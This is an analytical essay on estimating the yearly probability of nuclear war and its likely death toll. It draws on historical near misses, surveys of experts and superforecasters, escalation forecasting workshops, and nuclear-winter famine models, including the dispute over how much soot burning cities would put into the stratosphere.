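Because of the prior, halving the number of false alarms in the model does not halve the estimated risk. Fewer alarms mean fewer occasions on which the staff dealt with one correctly, so the estimated chance of a mistake per alarm goes up. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single value.

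The median estimate for nuclear war caused by false alarms is about the same as Hellman's 1% for nuclear war from any cause. If both were right, false alarms would cause nearly every nuclear war, so at least one of the estimates is probably off by a fair amount.

### What near misses add

Hellman uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner, to argue for using near misses to estimate risk. Until July 2000 it had never had a fatal crash, and by that measure it was the safest plane in the world. But its tyres failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary jets, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. The crash in 2000 began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank, a danger that anyone who had studied the earlier tyre failures could have seen.

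Nuclear near misses are harder to use because, in a simple calculation, their number has little effect on the estimate. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have turned into nuclear war. Suppose that 60 is the true number for the past 81 years, or 0.74 a year. Laplace's rule for zero wars out of 60 incidents gives a 1 in 62 chance of war per incident. Multiplying the two gives a yearly probability of 1.2%, the same as the estimate from the years without nuclear war alone. With 600 incidents it would still be 1.2%, and with six it would be 0.9%.

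The number of incidents makes so little difference to the estimate because each one is both another chance of war and another case in which war did not happen. People can therefore read the same list as a warning or as proof that the safeguards worked. A near miss changes the estimate only if someone can judge how close it came to war.

John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later put them at up to 1 in 100. Averaged over 81 years, the crisis alone would add 0.4% to 0.6% to the yearly probability of war by Kennedy's estimate, and up to about 0.01% by Bundy's. Kennedy's estimate may also have included a war without nuclear weapons.

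Later discoveries have not settled the question. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain ordered the torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman considers around 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that the submarine would have fired. Scouras points out that Kennedy and Bundy didn't know about the incident but could have allowed for such surprises, so it's unclear whether knowing would have changed either estimate.

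Giving the two men's estimates equal weight puts the chance of nuclear war at 21%. Lundgren calculates that this should fall to 11.5% given that no war happened. If the other Cold War crises together carried as much risk as the Cuban missile crisis, their peaceful end lowers it further, to 7.5%.

In 2022, according to Bunn, US agencies put the chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive stopped well short of Crimea, so the estimate was never tested. The overall chance of nuclear use was 50% multiplied by the chance of such a threat, or 10% if that chance was, for example, one in five. The chance of a full-scale war was lower still, because Putin might have used only a few weapons and the other side might not have replied in kind.

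Hellman's estimate for the same war was much higher than his usual 1% a year. In October 2022 he compared each year of the fighting to one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which is about a 17% chance of a major nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of three years passing without a major nuclear war is 58%, so the fact that none occurred is only weak evidence against his estimate.

False alarms look more reassuring. In 1960 American early-warning equipment reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty, but the cause was the rising moon. Rethink Priorities notes that in many of these incidents, officers found no sign of an attack on any other system and called off the alert. It calls this only very weak evidence that checking one system against another works.

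The case of Stanislav Petrov is harder to classify. On 26 September 1983 this Soviet officer saw satellite warnings of five incoming American missiles and reported them as a false alarm. He had no hard evidence for this, but he reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, and the satellite system was only months old. Sunlight had triggered the sensors. His judgement could count either as the last safeguard working or as a lucky departure from the rules, which called for treating the alarm as real.

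Lundgren's estimate of the risk from mishaps depends heavily on how Petrov's alarm is treated. He estimated the chance of nuclear war through crises and through mishaps during the 44 years of the Cold War, and counted the alarm as the one mishap that the Soviet system actually mistook for an attack. This gives mishaps a 35% chance of causing nuclear war over the whole period, compared with 15% if the incident is left out. Crises and mishaps together give 44%, or 1.3% a year, counting only those that actually happened. Lundgren's second measure, which allows for the Cold War having brought more or fewer of them and includes the risk of a conventional world war turning nuclear, gives 61%, or 2.1% a year. Halving or doubling all seven main inputs for crises and mishaps changes the 44% to between 7% and 91%, or 0.2% to 5.4% a year.

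### Survivorship bias

Another problem with the evidence so far is that only survivors can collect it. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds with a 1% yearly chance of such a war, about 443 would still have people in them after 81 years. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, about 992 would. The survivors in both cases would look back on the same 81 years without a nuclear war, so on this reasoning they could not use that record to work out which kind of world they live in. Philosophers call the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow".

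Some philosophers reply that being alive is itself evidence. More people survive where the risk is low than where it is high (992 against 443), so a person who is alive should lean towards low risk. This reasoning restores the ordinary calculation, but it is still disputed whether one's own existence can count as evidence in this way.

The bias depends on how much of humanity a war would kill. Among worlds with a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, 44% would have had none after 81 years. The table gives the share of living people whose world would have had no nuclear war, assuming a population of 8 billion and at most one war in each world.

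| Deaths in the war | Share of living people with a clean record |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 45% |
| 1 billion | 48% |
| 5 billion | 68% |
| Everyone | 100% |

For a war that kills up to about a billion people, the shares are so close to 44% that the record is nearly unbiased. The bias becomes serious when a war would kill most of humanity, and complete only when it would kill everyone. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which a war kills everyone. The bias would be somewhat stronger than the table suggests if the death rate were highest in the countries where most people who study the question live.

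Studying near misses only partly avoids the bias. Survivors can count false alarms fairly accurately, because almost all alarms would be harmless in any possible history. But if the wars being estimated would leave no survivors, people can only look back on alarms that ended safely, so they cannot learn from experience how often an alarm would lead to such a war.

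## Estimating the yearly probability of nuclear war from expert forecasts

Another way to estimate the probability is to ask well-informed people. They have the same 81 years of history as evidence, but they can also weigh factors that no formula captures, such as lapsed arms control treaties or a particular leader's willingness to take risks. Published forecasts range from about 0.05% to more than 2% a year, and much of that range exists because the forecasters answered different questions.

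### The 2024 survey of experts and superforecasters

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran it with the Open Nuclear Network, which works on nuclear risk. The team emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. To qualify, experts needed five years of work relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a graduate degree. To avoid a like-minded sample, the team asked people to nominate two colleagues who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would disagree. Of 171 qualified volunteers, 110 completed the main survey in spring 2024.

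The team also recruited 41 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median expert spent about 7.5 hours on the main survey and a follow-up about policies, and the median superforecaster spent about 13 hours. For comparison, 401 members of the public answered a shorter version of the survey.

Every participant estimated the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The incidents could have any cause, including accidents and terrorism, though some participants pointed out that killing so many people would require an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities.

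| Group | Median forecast by 2045 | Middle half of forecasts | Median per year | Middle half per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.25% | 0.05–1.0% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% | 0.007–0.11% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% | 0.05–2.1% |

The yearly figures come from the reverse formula, with a little under 21 years between the survey and 2045. The median expert's 5% probability by 2045 becomes 1 − 0.95^(1/20.7), or 0.25% a year. The experts disagreed with each other more than they disagreed with the superforecasters. A quarter of them gave a probability by 2045 of 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more.

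Williams and colleagues report medians because a few extreme answers have little effect on them. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, expected deaths should be calculated from the average. The top quarter of experts gave at least 18.5%, the next quarter at least 5% and the next at least 1%, so the average is at least 6% and probably much higher. Someone who trusts the experts as a group should therefore use more than 0.25% a year, but thinking the highest answers are careless is a reason to keep the median.

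Participants who gave high forecasts cited conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low forecasts cited the absence of nuclear use since 1945, the deterrent effect of assured retaliation, and better safety mechanisms.

The survey's shorter-term answers fit these totals poorly. The median expert saw a 1% chance of a deliberate, non-test nuclear detonation before 2030 and thought one would quadruple the risk of a catastrophe, to about 20%. For a detonation by a country that wrongly believed it was under attack, the median chance was 1.3%, and the risk of a catastrophe would triple to about 15%. A catastrophe has to begin with a detonation, so its chance before 2030 is at most about 1% × 20% + 1.3% × 15%, or 0.4%, which is roughly 0.07% a year. To reach 5% by 2045, the yearly risk after 2030 would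 have to be about four times as high. The superforecasters' medians imply a tenfold increase.

This check is rough, since the median answers to separate questions come from different people. Both groups may expect the 2030s to be much more dangerous, but it seems at least as likely that people give lower numbers when they work through the steps than when they give one overall figure.

The sample has important gaps. The survey was in English, and few participants came from Eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East, so the group had little direct experience of Russia, China or the Koreas. Most of the experts worked in universities and think tanks. They answered before the fighting between India and Pakistan and the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar announcement from Harvard's Belfer Center, includes the abstract of a later article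 on the survey, which gives the same medians of 5% and 1%.

### Other forecasts and what they define

Williams and colleagues list several earlier surveys. In a 1997 survey, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, and 23 non-experts gave 30%. In Senator Lugar's 2005 survey, 79 experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years.

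In 2015, the think tank PS21 (Project for Study of the 21st Century) polled 50 national security experts. They estimated a 6.8% chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War, which killed up to about 80 million people. PS21's announcement gives the forecast period as 20 years in one place and 25 in another, so the yearly probability is 0.35% or 0.28%. Williams and colleagues get 0.45% because they take the period to end in 2030.

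In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters made predictions about global catastrophes. Twelve nuclear experts and 88 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The experts' median was 8% and the superforecasters' was 4%. Participants also forecast the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people.

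*Nuclear weapons*, a guide by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, includes more figures from a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks, a 2018 forecast by Good Judgment Inc, and Metaculus in 2024, a website that pools its users' predictions.

The highest recent estimate of the risk of nuclear war, 2% a year, is from David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics. He gave it in Ghose's *The chances of you living 50 years are very small* (2026), an interview for Live Science. He doubled earlier estimates of 1% a year after the Cold War because the treaties have lapsed, an arms race has begun and there are now nine nuclear powers. He called the result "not a rigorous estimate".

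| Year | Forecasters | Event | Period | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Lugar survey | A nuclear attack | 10 years | 2.2% |
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat | 50 years | 0.7% |
| 2024 | Metaculus | A detonation as an act of war | – | 0.9% |
| 2018 | Good Judgment Inc | A detonation by a state that kills at least one person | – | 0.4% |
| 2024 | Metaculus | A nuclear exchange | – | 0.3% |
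| 2022 | Tournament | A weapon kills more than 1,000 people | To 2030 | 0.6% (experts), 0.5% (superforecasters) |
| 2008 | Catastrophic risks survey | A war kills at least 1 million | To 2100 | 0.4% |
| 2024 | Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | To 2045 | 0.25% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) |
| 2015 | PS21 | More deaths than in the Second World War | 20 or 25 years | 0.3–0.35% |
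| 2022 | Tournament | At least a tenth of humanity dies | To 2100 | 0.11% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) |
| 2026 | David Gross | Nuclear war of unstated size | Each year | 2% |

A dash marks forecasts for which 80,000 Hours does not state the original period. Apart from Gross's, the rows are ordered roughly from the smallest event to the largest, and the probabilities mostly fall down the table. Every forecast of a war that kills 10 million people or more is below 0.4% a year.

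The definition of nuclear war affects the estimates, most clearly where the same people judged events of different sizes. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' yearly probability was five to six times higher for 1,000 deaths than for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters' was about ten times higher. Metaculus forecasters rated a detonation as an act of war three times as likely as an exchange, in which both sides fire.

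PS21's respondents also judged the chances of particular conflicts over 20 years, and the same pattern holds. They gave a 9% chance to a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, 6% each to wars involving Iran and North Korea, 4% to one between Russia and NATO, and 1% or 2% to each of three others. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 27%, or 1.5% a year. That is around five times the group's figure for a war deadlier than the Second World War. They gave a further 17% chance to terrorists or other non-state groups setting off a nuclear device, or 0.9% a year. The Lugar survey's 2.2% may therefore be so high in large part because it counts terrorism.

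Differences in definition don't fully explain why the forecasts disagree. A nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people must be more likely than one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, because the first category includes the second. Yet superforecasters gave about 0.05% a year for the larger event in 2022 and about 0.05% a year for the smaller one in 2024. The two groups were not the same people, and the first made its forecasts a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Even so, forecasts of probabilities this small are evidently not reliable to within a factor of two or three.

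News reports have also misstated Gross's estimate. At 2% a year, the chance of a war reaches 50% after about 34 years, which is the source of the "35 years" in the interview. Live Science described this half-life as the average time until a war, but the average is 50 years. The headline's claim about living 50 more years is also wrong, since the chance of 50 years without a nuclear war at that rate is 36%. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* gives the half-life correctly but equates it with a 50% chance of human extinction, which would be right only if every nuclear war killed everyone.

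### Two numbers that are not probabilities

*Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke et al., 2025) describes an Atlantic Council survey of 357 strategists and foresight specialists, 48% of whom expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, up from 37% the year before. These figures are shares of respondents, so they don't show how likely each respondent thought nuclear use was. Treating the 48% as a probability would give 6.3% a year, well above the 3.6% upper limit that the historical record suggests for a constant rate.

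Suppose that people answer "yes" when they think an event is more likely than not. If all 357 had put the chance at 55% instead of 45%, the share saying yes would have risen from zero to 100%. A 48% share is compatible with an average probability anywhere from about 24%, if those who said yes were barely above 50% and the rest saw no risk, to about 74%, if those who said yes were certain and the rest were just below 50%.

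The share of respondents who expect nuclear use can also change abruptly, because a small shift in opinion can change many people's answers at once. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke et al., 2026) reports that only 22% of 447 respondents expected nuclear use in the next ten years. Reading the shares in the two surveys as probabilities would mean that the yearly risk fell from 6.3% to 2.5% in twelve months, a period that included four days of fighting between India and Pakistan and the strikes on Iran. Amy Woolf, a former nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, suggests in the report that respondents may have become less worried about Russia using nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

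Polls of the public need the same care. In February 2024, 67% of American adults thought a nuclear war within ten years was "very likely" or "fairly likely". That spring, Williams and colleagues asked members of the public for a probability, and the median answer was 10% over two decades, though the question covered only wars with at least 10 million deaths.

The Doomsday Clock is even less like a probability. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board set the clock four seconds closer to midnight than the year before. The board gives qualitative reasons, such as Russian nuclear threats, China's growing arsenal and the near absence of talks between nuclear adversaries, and it also takes climate change and new technologies into account. No rule converts seconds into a chance of war, so 85 seconds cannot serve as p, and the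 move from 89 seconds to 85 does not mean that the risk rose by 4% or 5%.

The board's reasons can still help a forecaster, but readers given only words have to guess the probability. According to Williams and colleagues, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took the odds to be favourable. In a 2018 survey, people took the phrase "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

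### Whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters

Expected deaths from nuclear war are five times higher at the experts' yearly probability of 0.25% than at the superforecasters' 0.05%. The historical record can't show which estimate is more accurate, because 81 years without such a war would be likely at either rate.

Unlike most nuclear experts, superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy. But they earned it mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months, which let them learn from their mistakes. Nobody has shown that their skill carries over to events two decades away that have almost never happened.

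The best long-range test is *Long range subjective probability* (2016), in which Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, and several colleagues looked back at forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that ran 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise. Nuclear use would probably come out of a fast-moving crisis, so the specialists' advantage may not carry over.

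Specialists may also overestimate the risk. People who think nuclear war is likely have more reason to make a career of preventing it, and specialists spend their days thinking about how it could start. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters about global threats in general. The two groups spent four months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading each other, but neither changed its forecasts much. If the superforecasters had been less pessimistic only because they lacked information, some of them should have moved towards the specialists' forecasts.

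Williams and colleagues tested skill indirectly using reciprocal scoring, in which each participant predicts the median expert's answers. The method assumes that people who judge a group's beliefs well also tend to judge events well. Superforecasters predicted the experts' figure for a catastrophe by 2045 better than the experts did, but experts did better on events before 2030, such as a war or a new nuclear-armed state. The third of experts who predicted the catastrophe figure least accurately had a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the most accurate third.

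That seems to favour low numbers, but it may be partly automatic, because people tend to assume that others agree with them and there is far more room to be wrong above 5% than below it. On the shorter-term questions, the experts who guessed best instead gave higher forecasts of catastrophe. Williams and colleagues say that the evidence linking such scores to real accuracy is limited.

None of this clearly favours one group. A central range of 0.05% to 0.25% a year seems reasonable, with 0.1% as a rough middle. Readers can use the top of the range if they trust specialist knowledge more, or the bottom if they trust track records more.

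### What forecasting can and cannot do

The most careful criticism comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which is itself based on a forecasting exercise. Researchers held three one-day workshops in 2024 on possible American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. In all, 36 people completed them, including nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Each workshop used four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths.

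Participants estimated the chance of moving up each step of a ladder:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary uses one against an American state.

They could also give chances for skipping steps. The answers, multiplied together, gave each participant's probability of nuclear use and of all-out war.

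The estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. For one of the China crises, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of all-out war were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If that crisis happened once every second, one participant's figures implied an all-out war after about 11 seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Expertise made no difference to how high or low the estimates were. The spread was so wide that the researchers could not say whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than crises with Russia or China.

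Participants said in discussion that nobody could know how a crisis would escalate, but their estimates implied much more confidence. The average participant assigned 70% to 75% of the probability of all-out war to just one of sixteen possible escalation routes, and participants disagreed about which one.

The Carnegie researchers still think forecasting can show how deeply experts disagree, help to find out why, and expose gaps between what people say and what their numbers imply. In their view, the uncertainty is about escalation itself, and refusing to use numbers would only hide it. But they doubt that forecasting can give leaders reliable estimates of how a particular action would change the risk. They urge forecasters to round to one significant figure, or even to the nearest power of ten, and to state the uncertainty prominently.

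The spread of twenty orders of magnitude overstates the difficulty of calculating expected deaths. Part of the spread comes from multiplying guesses. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets a total of 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the total. When Williams and colleagues asked experts for the total directly, the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of less than twenty. Some of that agreement may be misleading, since people who are unsure tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%.

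The exact size of the lowest estimates also hardly affects an average. If half of a panel puts the chance of war at 5% and the other half puts it near zero, the average is 2.5% whether "near zero" means one in a billion or one in a trillion. Expected deaths therefore depend on how many people give high estimates and whether those estimates are right.

The exercise had weaknesses that its organisers acknowledge. Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities. Participants could choose whether to estimate the chance of skipping steps, which may have favoured the step-by-step route. Each workshop covered a different country, so nobody could compare how separate groups judged the same crisis. The results are probabilities per crisis, and converting them into yearly probabilities would require knowing how often such crises occur.

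Scouras argues that estimates of the probability of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. This is a fair description of how people arrive at them. But someone who declines to estimate the probability still has to decide how much attention nuclear war deserves compared with cancer or road crashes, and that decision implies an estimate.

The forecasts suggest a yearly probability of roughly 0.3% to 1% for any use of a nuclear weapon in war, and roughly 0.05% to 0.3% for a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people. Multiplying the second range by 10 million would underestimate expected deaths, because 10 million is the minimum toll and some of these wars would kill a hundred times as many.

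## Estimating how many people a nuclear war would kill

Estimates of the death toll run from under 100,000 for a single bomb to more than 5 billion for a war between the United States and Russia. The size of the war explains most of this range. The rest comes mainly from disagreement about how many people far from the explosions would starve afterwards.

Blast, burns and radiation would kill people near the explosions within hours or weeks, and fallout would kill others downwind. Hunger and the breakdown of trade and medicine would cause deaths for years, including in countries that no bomb had hit. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Colorado, gives rough proportions for a large war in *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture at Stanford. He says explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, fallout about a tenth as many, and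 environmental damage and social collapse ten times as many as the explosions. Toon considers deaths from the explosions fairly easy to calculate and environmental deaths hard to predict.

### Direct deaths, from one submarine to a global war

Analysts estimate direct deaths by combining records from Hiroshima with population maps. The records show roughly what share of people died at each distance from the explosion, which had a yield of 15 kilotons, equal to the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. For a more powerful weapon, analysts increase those distances, draw the resulting circles around its likely targets and estimate how many people inside would die.

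*Accidental Nuclear War* (1998), by a team of doctors and arms control specialists, estimates how many people would die if one Russian submarine launched its missiles by accident. In the scenario, 48 warheads of 100 kilotons each reach eight American cities, and the firestorms kill 6,838,000 people, or about 140,000 per warhead. The method doesn't justify nearly that much precision, but the team considered the figure conservative. It leaves out fallout, which would probably expose millions more people to potentially lethal radiation.

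Toon and colleagues have modelled wars of several sizes between India and Pakistan. In their model, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons used on cities kill about 27 million people directly, and 250 such weapons kill 52 million. Raising the yield of each of the 250 weapons to 100 kilotons increases the explosive power nearly seven times but the deaths only about 2.4 times, to 127 million. Doubling the number of 100-kiloton weapons to 500 adds only 29%, for a total of 164 million, presumably because the first 250 already hit the most crowded places.

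During the Cold War, the US government estimated how many people an all-out war between the superpowers would kill. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, gathered these estimates in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). They ranged from 20 million to 160 million deaths in a country attacked with a large part of the enemy's arsenal. The range is wide mainly because the studies made different assumptions about how many people could take shelter or leave the cities in time. The studies left out deaths from hunger and disease in later years.

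Arsenals have shrunk since 1979, but newer scenarios cover more countries. In one of them, which Xia and colleagues (2022) used in their research on famine, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany, directly killing 360 million people. The assumption that every weapon hits a city or industrial area is pessimistic, because real war plans also include missile silos and bases in thinly populated places.

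### How researchers model famine

Direct deaths reach a few hundred million at most, so estimates in the billions depend on nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities could cause. Researchers calculate the deaths in steps, each using the result of the one before.

1. Explosions set cities on fire. If enough burns at once, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a single blaze that draws in air from all sides and sends up a tall column of smoke.
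2. The smoke carries soot upwards. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it, rises further and spreads around the world for years.
3. The soot blocks sunlight and the ground cools. In the climate model that Xia and colleagues used, average temperatures over farmland fall by up to 1.5°C after a war that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and by up to 14.8°C after one that puts 150 million tonnes there. The whole planet was about 5°C cooler than now in the last ice age.
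4. Crops fail or ripen too late. World production of calories from the main crops falls by 7% in the smallest war, by up to 50% with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% with 150 million tonnes.
5. People run short of food. How many starve depends on stocks, on trade between countries, and on whether people eat the grain that now feeds animals.

The amount of soot in the second step comes from a multiplication:

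soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel burned per square metre × share that becomes soot × share that reaches the stratosphere

Suppose that fires burn 1,000 square kilometres of city and consume 100 kilograms of material per square metre, or 100 million tonnes in total. If 2% of that becomes soot and 80% of the soot reaches the stratosphere, the stratosphere receives 1.6 million tonnes. If each of the four inputs is half as large, it receives 0.1 million tonnes, a sixteenth as much. Modest disagreements about each input can therefore lead to very different estimates of how severe a nuclear winter would be.

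Xia and colleagues extended the calculation to food supplies. They assumed that people would use up all stored food in the first year and that countries would stop trading food. They modelled maize, rice, wheat, soybeans and sea fish directly and applied the average crop loss to all other crops. For their headline totals, they assumed that people would eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock. They also assumed that each country would distribute its food so that as many people as possible received 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else received none.

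| War | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | Soot (million tonnes) | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 5 | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 16 | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 27 | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 37 | 2.1 billion |
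| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 47 | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 150 | 5.3 billion |

Adding the totals in the last column to the direct deaths would count some people twice, because Xia and colleagues used the 2010 population of the countries they studied, 6.7 billion, and did not subtract people the bombs had already killed. The world now has almost a fifth more people than in 2010, and more food.

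Most of the people who went hungry would live in countries that took no part in the war. After a war that produced 16 million tonnes of soot, the food available would fall by 89% in North Korea, 56% in Russia and 41% in China, but by only 0.2% in India. Farms at high latitudes would be hit hardest because their growing seasons are already short. The figure for India covers only the change in climate, not the destruction of India's roads, ports and farms.

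### How far trade and food choices change the toll

Xia and colleagues' assumption that food trade would stop has a large effect on its own. They calculate that if trade had stopped in 2010, with normal harvests and no war, 5.2% of the world's people, or about 350 million, could not have lived on food from their own country. That is more than the 255 million deaths in the smallest war. The war total is lower only because people in that scenario also eat half of the livestock grain. Most of the 255 million deaths therefore result from the assumed end of trade rather than the soot.

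If the world instead shared its food equally, the smallest war would leave enough for everyone to stay normally active, even if farmers fed their animals as usual. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough if people ate all the grain meant for livestock and households wasted nothing. A US–Russian war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot would cut the world's food supply by more than 70% even if households wasted nothing, and sharing the rest equally could not feed everyone.

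Other researchers think that even this famine might be avoidable. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026), a review by Florian Jehn, describes a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues. They found that if trade continued and food production changed quickly and on a large scale, many of the famine deaths, perhaps all, could be prevented. Farmers would move hardy crops to warmer regions, and others would grow seaweed and make protein from microbes in tanks. Jehn wrote the review with help from ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after disasters and so has a stake in such foods.

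Jehn sees no physical obstacle to growing enough food and thinks the problem is political. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, a far smaller shock, exporting countries restricted sales to protect their own supplies. Nobody has worked out how trade would continue after a nuclear war, and the world stores only about nine months' worth of food.

Some omissions instead lead the famine models to underestimate deaths. The countries at war would lose much of their industry, and the resulting shortage of fertiliser and pesticides could cut harvests by up to 70%, partly in addition to the losses from cold. Crop models have also never had to simulate light as dim as a severe nuclear winter would bring. Jehn reports that researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED are growing plants under such light to find out how they respond.

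The estimates of deaths from regional wars look too high, because governments could feed most people with only moderate cooperation. The estimate for a US–Russian war could be about right if 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere.

### The dispute over soot

Scientists largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). They disagree about whether the fires from a nuclear war would put that much soot there.

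In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the India–Pakistan war with 100 weapons. Earlier studies had mostly assumed how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise, but Reisner's team simulated a burning city and the rise of its smoke. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the cooling was much smaller than the Rutgers group had calculated.

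In 2019, Alan Robock of Rutgers University, a co-author of the famine study, and several colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had chosen an area with too little to burn and winds that kept a firestorm from forming, and had simulated the fire for too short a time. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available. The Los Alamos team answered that the Rutgers group's assumptions were too pessimistic.

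Later work suggests that much of the disagreement is about fuel. Wagman and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, found in 2020 that smoke from a sparsely built area tends to stay low, while smoke from a dense one can reach the stratosphere. Moisture also carries soot higher, because water vapour gives off heat as it condenses in the rising smoke. Researchers still don't know how burnable modern cities are, and Existential Crunch describes views ranging from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

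Direct evidence is scarce. Hiroshima's wooden houses burned easily, while many modern cities are largely concrete. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 support one step of the theory, because their smoke reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it further. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table would. Toon says nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, which would help to settle the composition of the soot.

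Ross points out that university researchers mostly find a severe risk of nuclear winter, while researchers at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in doubting it, since a nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. He concedes that their criticisms are often fair and that neither side has been politically neutral. Affiliation is a reason to check each group's inputs, but it isn't evidence of how much soot a burning city would produce.

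The dispute over soot matters less for the largest wars than for small ones. If the Rutgers group's soot figures are ten times too high, a US–Russian war would produce 15 million tonnes instead of 150 million. In the table, 16 million tonnes leaves over 900 million people without food if trade stops. On the same assumption, an India–Pakistan war with 100 weapons would produce only 0.5 million tonnes, and its effect on harvests would probably be small. A result like Reisner's could therefore nearly rule out a nuclear winter after a small war without ruling out a dangerous one after a large war.

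### The National Academies report and the UN panel

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review by the National Academies, which Congress requested in its defence legislation for 2021. The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It traced the effects of nuclear war from the explosions to the social consequences and listed the uncertainties at each step. These accumulate, and are greatest for how cities burn and what they emit, and for how people and economies respond. Fallout was outside the committee's remit.

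The committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It noted that some earlier studies assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, although about half is more likely, and that many assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. Its largest scenario has fewer than half of the 4,400 weapons in Xia and colleagues' US–Russian war. If each warhead produced as much soot as in that war, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, which falls between the table's last two rows. The amount would be lower if some warheads hit targets outside cities, as the committee recommends assuming.

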